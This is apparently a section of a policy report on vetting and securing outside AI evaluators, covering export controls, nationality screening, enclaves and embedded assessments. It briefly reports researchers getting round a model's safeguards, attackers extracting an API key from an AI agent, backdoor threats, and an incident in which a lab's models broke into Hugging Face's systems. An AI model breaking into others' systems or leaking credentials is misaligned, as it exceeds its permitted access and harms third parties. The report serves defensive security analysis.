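In January 2026 the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, ordered its staff to look for automated ways to vet and continuously monitor researchers. Its *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* also announces a shared database of risk reviews and more annual spot checks. C4ISRNET reports that the department's chief digital and AI office is responsible for finding the tools.

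Suppose, in an invented example, that one award in 1,000 has a serious hidden problem, or 27 in all, and that an AI tool finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other awards. It would flag about 24 awards with a real problem and 1,349 without one. Two people could not review every award, but they could review the flagged ones in a year, at fewer than three each per working day. However, there would be 56 false alarms for every real case, and officials would do considerable harm if they treated a flag as a finding.

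A House committee used AI tools to help prepare a 2025 report on Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners. According to C4ISRNET, the report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors. The report also listed a Chinese author's paper as Pentagon-funded because it cited work that the American military had paid for.

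Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities compares such errors to those of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme in which prosecutors charged dozens of scientists and later dropped many of the cases. He argues that AI systems trained on citations and affiliations can repeat the investigators' mistakes, such as treating an old connection as a current one. David Cattler, who ran the agency that vets people for US security clearances until September 2025, is more optimistic about automation, but also wants human analysts to judge context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would use AI for dull work such as comparing funders' names with blacklists. He warns that some harmful ties leave no record that a machine could read.

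The Pentagon told C4ISRNET that it does not normally disclose the criteria it uses to assess threats, whether a person or a machine applies them. As with California's law, this secrecy makes the checks harder to evade, but it may also make it hard for researchers to challenge a mistake. Federal agencies must not discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin when they review researchers for foreign influence. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in January 2026 that five agencies, including the Pentagon, had adopted safeguards against such discrimination to varying degrees.

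In August 2026, the Pentagon passed some of the vetting back to universities by telling 30 of them to audit research partners it considered security threats, according to Bennet (2026) in *Department of War Directs 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Ties*.

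## Foreign staff, export controls and nationality

Evaluators in the United States can largely decide how closely to screen their staff, but they have less discretion over how they treat nationality. Export law may require an organisation to get a government licence before its staff show technical information to a foreign colleague, even one who works in the same office and is under no suspicion.

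Under the deemed-export rule, as described in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Green-card holders are not foreign persons, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can see the same material as an American, while a Canadian on a work visa may need a licence.

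### A chemist runs a test

Suppose a nonprofit in Boston hires a foreign chemist to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon. One of the model's answers contains a production method that appears in no textbook. The chemist may have needed a licence to read that answer, depending on the information in it, which of two sets of rules covers it, and the chemist's nationality.

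Export controls exempt published information, so they would not cover an answer copied from a library book. Confidential test results usually don't qualify as published. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answers may not qualify either, because a model can combine public facts into something new and gives its answer to one user rather than the public. The Law Reform Institute, a legal research group, tested public models from four American developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category of weapon. The testers asked plain questions without trying to bypass the safeguards. They did not build a system to check whether the answers were right.

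The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department, cover technology with both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), run by the State Department, cover military technology and are much stricter. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) examines how both sets of rules apply to biological tests and says that chemical tests raise similar problems. The table applies that analysis, and Just Security's account of the rules for Chinese nationals, to the chemist.

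| Chemist's status | Published information | Controlled under the EAR | Controlled under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen or green-card holder | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| British citizen | No licence | Often no licence, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group | Authorisation needed |
| South African citizen | No licence | Licence probably needed | Authorisation needed |
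| Chinese citizen | No licence | Licence probably needed | The State Department's policy is to refuse |

The 43 members of the Australia Group try to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Britain's membership helps the British chemist only under the EAR. The ITAR has some exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but they don't cover information about biological agents.

The nonprofit cannot work out in advance which rules will apply, because nobody knows what the model will produce. Deciding which rules cover an answer can take an expert hours, and by then the chemist has read it. A licence takes a month or more, while developers have often given evaluators between one and five weeks with a model. Both departments can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, but these would suit a permanent employee much better than a specialist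 hired for a fortnight.

It is also unclear who would be breaking the law. According to Just Security, the developer is probably the exporter when its closed model gives a controlled answer, because the developer decides who gets access. Civil liability is strict, so being tricked by a prompt is not an automatic defence. But if an American at the nonprofit then emails the transcript to a British colleague in California, the nonprofit has made a second export.

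Lawfare notes that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover information necessary to develop or use equipment and software for cyberattacks, which arguably includes some of what a model writes during a test of its hacking ability.

Bloomfield and colleagues worry that developers will respond to export controls by using only American testers or by testing less. In October 2025, OpenAI complained of "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower exception for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. They cite no case of the government penalising an evaluator, so the harm so far seems to come from caution and delay. They also concede that export law has a benefit, because a developer that could be liable for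 its model's answers has good reason to find out what they are.

### The June 2026 order

In the chemist's case, the government would control particular answers. In June 2026 it went much further and controlled access to two models, regardless of what users asked.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method involved only routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same software flaws.

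At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

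Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes that fear as reasonable given the models' reported hacking abilities, but says that requiring a licence for every foreigner on those grounds is unprecedented.

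On 26 June Lutnick eased some of the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The controls on Fable remained. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time.

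The order ended without settling whether letting foreigners use Fable counts as an export. Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review argues that a person who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights, design or code, so nothing has been "released" to them. The government's best reply is probably distillation, since a rival can train an imitation on enough of Fable's answers. But the EAR already exclude the machine-readable form of a program from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

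If the critics are right, a foreign evaluator with black-box access needs a licence only for any controlled information the model outputs, not for the access itself. An evaluator who holds the weights has a weaker case for going without a licence, because the weights probably count as technology. The department's head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). An evaluator with foreign staff could therefore get very little warning of another such order.

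### What it did to outside evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had tested both models, so the order came too late to disrupt that work, but it did stop any follow-up that needed the public model. Even American evaluators with no foreign staff lost access to that model, because Anthropic had turned it off.

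The partial return on 26 June probably helped evaluators little. Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure, which doesn't seem to include nonprofits that test models. When Anthropic announced its improved safeguards, the outside testers it named were from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. No evaluator appears to have published an account of cancelled tests or of foreign staff taken off a project, so the practical damage over those 18 days is hard to judge.

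Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the UK AI Security Institute early access, though similar American organisations got it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra only days before. On 25 September, Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Washington wanted to examine new American models before the British did.

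*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes Anthropic's decision to White House pressure, though Anthropic had given ITPro no explanation. The administration dropped its request in October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The institute's staff have all passed British government checks, and some probably hold clearances that no nonprofit could arrange. They were still denied access because the White House was choosing among governments, not individuals. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that access rules made this way could leave "the very people meant to provide assurance least able to give it".

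### Technology control plans and "substantive contacts"

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreigners around controlled technology for decades. They use a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access the technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six things in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks.

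The nonprofit in Boston might be able to keep its chemist if the chemist writes the test questions from published literature and an American colleague reads the answers first and passes on only what is safe to share. Just Security suggests excluding a Chinese chemist from tests designed to draw out weapons information, while still allowing some access to the model. It also recommends that labs log what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. An evaluator would probably have to keep its own log, because some developers promise not to retain evaluators' queries.

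A plan's screening can borrow the "substantive contacts" test, a review of a person's travel and ties abroad, from section 126.18 of the ITAR. Under that section, nationality alone does not bar anyone, and an employer can rely on a security clearance from the host government instead of the test.

The test can give quite different results from a passport check. A Chinese citizen who left China at six and has no ties there would pass, while a British consultant with a business in Shenzhen would get a closer look. But an employer who treats every call to parents in China as a warning sign is in effect testing for nationality again. The employer has to ask what the contact involves and whether anyone could use it as leverage.

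### How many AI researchers are foreign

Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Center for Security and Emerging Technology figures cited by Just Security. That share would include an American with a degree from Oxford. MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Of AI researchers educated in China, 72% now work at American institutions.

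None of these figures shows the share who are foreign persons under US export law, because many of the people counted have since become citizens or permanent residents. The labs don't publish that share. Comparable figures for evaluators may not exist, and a percentage would mean little for an organisation with 25 technical staff, where one new hire changes it by about four points. At a British evaluator, nearly everyone is probably a foreign person under US law.

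These numbers are why the June order alarmed the industry. According to *The Information*, as cited by Just Security, administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether. The companies objected, and the executive order on AI that the president signed on 2 June did not include the ban.

### The argument over the national laboratories

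Politicians have argued longest about banning citizens of adversary countries from the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Mike Lee, chairman of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, said at a hearing in February 2025 that former laboratory researchers were helping China develop hypersonic missiles and submarines (*Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*, 2025). Paul Dabbar, who managed the laboratories in the first Trump administration, said he found when he took the job that staff could legally work for China while employed at the laboratories. The three nuclear weapons laboratories already bar citizens of adversary countries, and Dabbar suggested extending that ban to the rest.

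In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from all 17 national laboratories. New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), which relays an *Epoch Times* report, reports their argument that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and that the state intimidates people abroad. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were approved to work at the laboratories in fiscal year 2024, and the senators thought this was too many for the department to vet. They added that China increasingly hides people's links to the Communist Party.

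The point about the law is stronger than it may seem, because vetting looks at what a person has done, while the senators fear what an honest person might do later if officials threatened a parent. But an American citizen with a mother in Shanghai faces the same threat and would keep their job under the proposed ban. Employers would also need to know how often Chinese officials make such demands of scientists abroad, which they can't learn from the law.

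Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted strong safeguards but pointed to what the United States could lose from a ban. International students earn 60% of American doctorates in computer science. Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who worked on the atomic bomb, came from countries that were at war with the United States. Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer for East Asia, told the committee that China deliberately uses scientists and students to collect technology, and that American defences aimed at professional spies miss them. She also said that the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity had to be protected.

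### The China Initiative

Critics of nationality-based screening often cite the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Its stated purpose was to counter economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many of its academic cases were about undisclosed Chinese funding or positions.

*MIT Technology Review* built a database of the prosecutions in December 2021 and found 77 cases with more than 140 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. That share somewhat understates the prosecutors' success, because many cases were still open and some defendants were abroad, beyond the reach of American courts.

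The prosecutions of academics went badly for the government. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after a first jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The best-known success was the conviction of Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent. When the department ended the programme, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said a review had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute. He conceded that grouping the cases under China's name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to that country.

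To measure the effect on scientists, Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-American researchers at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them.

The survey came at the height of the controversy, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. The same study also used the addresses on scientists' papers to count departures. The number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the increase sped up after 2018. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities must account for some of the increase, so the initiative's share is uncertain, though it seems unlikely to be zero.

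### How well nationality predicts espionage

Nationality probably carries some information about espionage risk. China runs large efforts to recruit its citizens abroad, and it has more leverage over them than over most other people. A ban based on nationality could still be a poor idea, because spies are rare in every group.

Suppose 10,000 people have sensitive access to AI models, and 1,000 of them are Chinese nationals. Suppose also that one in 100 of the Chinese nationals is working for a foreign service, against one in 1,000 of everybody else. These numbers are invented and make nationality a strong predictor, with a tenfold difference in risk. There are then ten spies among the Chinese nationals and nine among the other 9,000 people. The chance that a given Chinese national is a spy is

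P(spy | Chinese) = P(Chinese | spy) × P(spy) ÷ P(Chinese) = (10/19 × 0.0019) ÷ 0.1 = 1%

Ten of the 19 spies are Chinese nationals, so a ban on Chinese nationals would leave nine spies in place. It would also remove 99 honest people for every spy, because only 1% of the Chinese nationals are spies. If espionage were ten times rarer in both groups, the ban would remove 999 honest people for every spy.

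Suppose an employer instead reviews the contacts and conduct of all 10,000 people, and the review flags 60% of the spies and 5% of the honest staff. It would flag about 11 spies and 499 honest people, which is slightly more spies than the ban would find, with half as many false alarms. This result depends heavily on the 5% rate. If the review flagged more than about 11% of honest staff, it would produce more false alarms per spy found than the ban. A careless contacts test could easily exceed that rate in a field with so many immigrants. Still, an employer can respond to a flag by talking to the person or moving them to a different project, rather than taking away their job as a ban does.

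The case for exclusion looks stronger from the viewpoint of a single small organisation. With the same risks, an evaluator with 30 staff, three of them Chinese nationals, has a 5.6% chance of employing at least one spy. Replacing the three with people from other countries would reduce that to 3.0%. An employer might well think the reduction worthwhile for a post that handles model weights and has several equally good candidates. The trade-off is much worse if one of the three is the only person there who understands nerve agents.

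Nobody has a reliable figure for the difference in risk. Cases from the China Initiative don't provide one, because prosecutors were looking for links to China and so found defendants who had them. A ban would also shrink the difference, because a foreign service that could no longer use its own citizens would put more effort into recruiting everyone else. Victor Rocha, who spied for Cuba for four decades, was an American citizen, and so was Ahmad Abouammo, one of the two Twitter employees charged with working for Saudi Arabia.

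## Limiting what a compromised evaluator can take

Personnel vetting will miss some people, and it cannot stop someone who has stolen an honest evaluator's password. A developer can still limit the damage by restricting what an evaluator's account or computer can do, whoever is using it. Which restrictions matter most depends on the evaluator's access.

### The RUSI matrix

The earlier risk ratings by Hurel and colleagues come from a matrix of access types against risks. Their Google-supported taskforce at RUSI drew on 39 experts through individual consultations and three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops included AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and policy experts, some from frontier labs. The taskforce considered only closed models and private evaluators, so the results do not cover government testers.

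Each row of the matrix is a type of access, from sending a model queries to reaching the servers it runs on. The columns are things that could go wrong:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of the know-how behind it
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- using it to cause harm
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that outlasts its purpose

A combination is high risk if the attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if it helps only indirectly. The ratings therefore describe how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how likely an attack is. In the earlier formula, they relate to V, the value of what a spy could reach, rather than to the chance of recruiting the evaluator.

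Permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. It is high risk in four of the eight columns: tampering, bypassing safeguards, causing harm and lingering access. Someone with this permission could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Unlike a jailbreak, which lasts only for one session, a backdoor would affect everyone who later used that version of the model.

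Hurel and colleagues consider querying a model and seeing its test results the least dangerous kinds of access overall. Their ratings don't quite support this, because each has one high rating, while access to configuration settings, such as the system prompt, has none.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Developers disclose few incidents, which makes it hard to tell proven risks from theoretical ones. The matrix cites research for many entries, but not for those on stolen credentials. METR's stolen API key is a real example of that risk, so a threat without a citation isn't necessarily hypothetical.

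The taskforce paid much less attention to the evaluators themselves. Apart from the staff screening already mentioned, its table of controls has only two short entries on screening people, "third-party vetting" and access tiers based partly on clearance, both meant to prevent harmful use. Hurel and colleagues name insiders among the likely culprits for tampering, but their table has no row for tampering. The nearest entry is sandboxed fine-tuning (retraining a model in an isolated environment), which they list as a defence against jailbreaks. The table also has no row for interviewing engineers or reading internal messages, which became part of some evaluators' work in 2026.

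### Limits on accounts and files

Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls in their table. This helps when an evaluator is compromised, because the controls do not depend on how well a small nonprofit screens or equips its staff.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its task requires. For example, a developer can issue a login that works for one model and one type of test. The contractor whose login gave hobbyists access to Claude Mythos Preview had wider access than the job needed. Under least privilege, the hobbyists would have reached only the models the contractor was supposed to test, although the contractor could still have shared the login.

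Expiring credentials limit how long a theft can continue. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that leaked keys can stay valid for months. If a key is stolen at a random point in its life and nobody notices, the thief can use a 90-day key for 45 days on average, and a one-week key for three and a half days. Expiry helps less if the thief can also steal the replacement. METR's attackers got their key by asking an AI agent on a researcher's server, and they could have asked again. Expiry also doesn't stop a recruited evaluator who is still under contract, because the developer will keep renewing the key.

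Logging can help a developer notice and end a theft, though it doesn't prevent one. It conflicts with promises not to keep evaluators' queries, but a developer could ease that conflict by recording when an account sends queries, how many it sends and to which model, without keeping the text. The developer might then notice an account that suddenly sends ten times its usual traffic or tries a model outside its assignment, but would not notice someone who asks an unreleased model a few dangerous questions a day.

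A no-export environment lets evaluators read and analyse material but not remove copies of it. American courts have for years used a similar arrangement in patent cases, where experts may read the other side's source code on secured computers under rules that forbid taking copies away and require a log of every inspection. Some research centres that hold health data let researchers analyse it on site, and the centres check the results before release.

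Limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than they protect documents, because weights are much larger. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and an evaluator's computer can send out at most one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. The 2,000 or so pages that Linwei Ding copied from Google would come to about six megabytes as plain text, at three kilobytes a page, which is less than 1% of the daily limit. A developer therefore has to check the content of outgoing data as well as the amount.

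An evaluator can also photograph the screen. Visitors to American facilities for highly sensitive intelligence must hand over their phones and other devices, but a developer cannot enforce such a rule in an evaluator's home. Contracts that require evaluators to delete data or report breaches help with honest mistakes, but someone already working for a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to honour them.

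### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Before a developer sends a secret model there, or an evaluator sends secret test questions, each can check what software the enclave is running. In this check, called attestation, the chip signs a record of the software with a built-in key, and a verification service compares the record with what the parties expect. They can then run the questions on the model without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model.

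In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial that OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran with staff from the UK's AI institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential data.

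Each party kept its material on its own server and provided a made-up version in the same format, which a researcher could use to write the test code. Both parties then reviewed and approved the code and the rules for who could see the results. Their servers sent the model and the questions over an encrypted channel to an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down, erasing what remained.

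The trial worked. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed from this kind of enclave at less than 5%.

However, the test was very small, using only five questions and GPT-2. The largest models run on many chips at once, and the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model. The institute's researchers could also see GPT-2's architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a real model. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, consider the basic research problems solved but expect the largest models to need significant engineering work.

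In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets, described in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the hardware as an H100 enclave in Google's cloud. This is much stronger evidence that two organisations can protect real assets this way than the GPT-2 trial was. But Flash Lite is a lightweight model, so the trial doesn't show whether the method works for the largest ones.

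An ordinary programming interface already keeps the weights away from evaluators. For black-box tests, an enclave therefore mainly protects the evaluator's questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) identified evaluators' privacy as a particular weakness of existing methods.

Enclaves could do more to prevent theft in white-box tests, because an evaluator could run approved code on a model's internals without holding the weights. The developer's reviewers would have to make sure the code could not smuggle the weights out in the results. A compromised evaluator would still receive those results, and the developer could not read the prompts to look for misuse. So the developer's main protection would be to review the code beforehand, which works better for a fixed list of questions than for an open-ended attempt to break a model's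 safeguards.

### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work. They usually work in the developer's offices, but they can also work remotely. The aim is to examine risks that outsiders cannot see through an interface, such as what the company's own AI agents have permission to do. Evaluators might test live systems, interview engineers, sit in on meetings, and read incident logs or board minutes.

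Charnock and colleagues identify METR's placement at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks at the company testing part of the system that monitors its AI agents.

That summer, METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI to investigate an incident in which the company's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They planned to spend two days there but needed six. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries using AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Remote evaluators can usually query the model they are testing, so in that respect METR and Redwood had less access on site than remote evaluators usually have.

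An assessment can run for a fixed period, until the evaluators have answered agreed questions, or with no end date. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessments because developers' internal systems change quickly. Regulators in other industries already keep staff on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American bank supervisors keep a permanent presence at the largest banks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators ongoing access before METR's current team arrived at the company in October. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded assessments.

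The developer and the evaluators should agree in advance on what happens to the findings. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not findings that merely look bad. A senior employee responsible for safety would oversee the response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

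The proposed security terms for embedded evaluators include many of the controls that developers use for remote evaluators. The developer would provide the computers, require two-factor authentication, limit session length, log activity and be able to cut off access quickly. It could also escort evaluators, keep them away from unrelated teams, restrict copies that leave the building, and have lawyers review their notes. The two sides would also have to agree on who approves the embedded staff.

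These restrictions can hinder the assessment. An evaluator who needs permission to open each document will struggle to follow up an unexpected finding, and engineers may speak less freely in front of an escort. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or, for some work, its senior alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended. Least privilege would still apply, but evaluators doing that work would need broad access.

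### Better security, bigger secrets

When evaluators work on site, the lab's own security protects their work. A company laptop that the lab monitors would be much harder to break into than the researcher's server that exposed METR's key. The lab also does not have to send sensitive files or credentials to a small organisation whose security it knows less about.

But an embedded evaluator sees more, including things nobody meant to show them. They may overhear a conversation about another project, and employees may say things over lunch that they would not put in an official document. Some of this is tacit knowledge, such as how engineers approach a security problem or which weaknesses worry them.

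The effect on a spy's choice depends on how much of the new material the evaluator can take away. Suppose a remote evaluator has access to material worth 10 to a spy, of which 8 is in files and 2 is information the evaluator could remember. Suppose an embedded evaluator sees material worth 80, with 60 in files and 20 in memory. If the lab's controls prevent 90% of the loss from files, the spy can still get

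60 × 0.1 + 20 = 26

The controls remove about two-thirds of the embedded evaluator's value as a target, but that evaluator is still worth 2.6 times as much as the remote one. Even perfect control of files would leave a value of 20, twice the remote evaluator's total. Assuming equal costs, the two would be equally attractive targets only if the embedded evaluator's chance of being compromised were about 38% of the remote evaluator's. These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on how much useful information a person can remember.

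Whether on-site work is safer also depends on what it replaces. Charnock and colleagues argue that it improves security compared with equally deep remote access. In the example, a remote evaluator with the same material and no file controls would be worth 80 to a spy, so moving that person into the lab would greatly improve security. If the alternative is a black-box login, moving on site makes the evaluator a more valuable recruit. Most evaluators who move into a lab are probably closer to the second case, since developers rarely gave outsiders such deep access before.

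### Files and memories

The table compares how the main controls would work against a thief with a stolen login, an evaluator who copies files, and an evaluator who repeats what they remember. The entries are judgements based on how each control works, because no one has published measurements of how well these controls stop compromised evaluators.

| Control | Stolen login | Copied files | Remembered information |
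|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits what the thief can reach | Limits what there is to copy | Protects what the evaluator never sees |
| Expiring credentials | Shorten the theft | Help only once access should have ended | No effect |
| Logging | Can reveal unusual use | Can reveal large transfers | Can show what the evaluator opened |
| No-export environment | The thief can read but not download | Strong, except against photographs | No effect |
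| Secure enclave | Hides the weights | Protects the weights, but not the results | Protects what stays inside it |
| Company computers | Make a remote login much harder | Strong if the lab restricts copying | No effect |
| Confidentiality agreements | No effect | Deter some people | Deter some people |

Nobody can memorise a model's weights, which consist of billions of numbers, but an evaluator can easily remember that a promising training method failed, or which engineer has access to the weights. A spy might value that engineer's name more than a folder of documents, and the evaluator could pass it on in a phone call.

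The best protection is to keep evaluators from learning information they don't need. Developers can seat them away from unrelated teams and limit their access to the internal message channels the assessment requires. METR's project codenames and restrictions similarly limit what its own staff learn. After a compromise, the developer can use logs to see which documents the evaluator opened and assume their contents were taken. It can then change passwords or redesign a security system, though it has no record of what the evaluator overheard.

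Charnock and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods, during which evaluators could not join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an embedded evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs immediately. The wait also gives the evaluator's knowledge time to go out of date. It does little against a foreign intelligence service, which can recruit the evaluator while they still work at the lab.

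Replacing evaluators regularly could make this problem worse. A lab could keep one team of six for a whole year or use three teams of six for four months each. If each person has a 0.25% chance of being compromised over the year, before or after leaving, the chance of at least one compromise is about 1.5% with six people and 4.4% with 18. Rotation would probably increase the expected loss, because newcomers usually learn quickly in their first few weeks. If they learned at a steady rate instead, each member of the rotating teams would know only a third as much as someone who stayed all year, and the expected loss would be about the same. The 12 people who had already left would also be working on computers that the lab no longer monitored.

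## Who should vet evaluators, and what it costs their independence

Technical controls do little to stop evaluators from disclosing what they remember, so someone still has to decide which evaluators to trust. Whoever decides learns about their debts, relatives and foreign ties, and gains some power over who examines the lab.

### Four arrangements

An evaluator can screen its own staff, as METR does. The lab, a government, or an accrediting body shared by several labs and evaluators could also screen them. The last row of the table describes how such a body would probably work.

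| Who vets | Who sees the personal data | Who decides | Who pays | What a refused person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Its managers and any firm they hire | The evaluator, though the lab can still deny access | The evaluator | Complain to the employer or use employment law |
| Lab | The lab's security staff | The lab | The lab | Very little, unless the access agreement allows an appeal |
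| Government | Investigators and the sponsoring agency | The agency, though the lab still controls access | Usually the taxpayer | Often appeal through an official process |
| Accrediting body | The body's reviewers | The body | Labs, evaluators or both, through fees | Use whatever appeal the body offers |

A ten-person nonprofit would struggle to screen itself. A manager might have to read about the debts of a colleague at the next desk, and nobody is well placed to screen the founder. A professor would have a similar problem screening doctoral students, whose careers depend on the professor. Either could hire an outside firm, but the AI lab would then have to trust a check it had not seen.

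The largest labs have the expertise to vet evaluators, and letting them do it would cost a nonprofit almost nothing. But each lab would then learn which of the people evaluating it are short of money. If five labs each vet the same ten evaluators, that makes 50 checks, which would cost $150,000 at a hypothetical price of $3,000 each. If all five labs accepted one check per evaluator, the total would be $30,000.

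A small evaluator cannot apply for an American security clearance on its own. RAND explains that a federal agency has to sponsor the applicant, who must need classified information for official duties. An unreleased commercial model is not normally classified, so a nonprofit or university group that tests only such models has no obvious way to qualify.

An accrediting body could copy a British scheme. Under the UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021), accredited contractors can sponsor their own employees for national security vetting, and must manage the risks of employing vetted staff. The government approves the company but still vets each person. A similar scheme for AI could approve an evaluation organisation once and then let it put forward individuals. The paperwork would be a much heavier burden for a ten-person organisation than for a large company like Accenture, though a university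 could perhaps get accredited for all its research groups.

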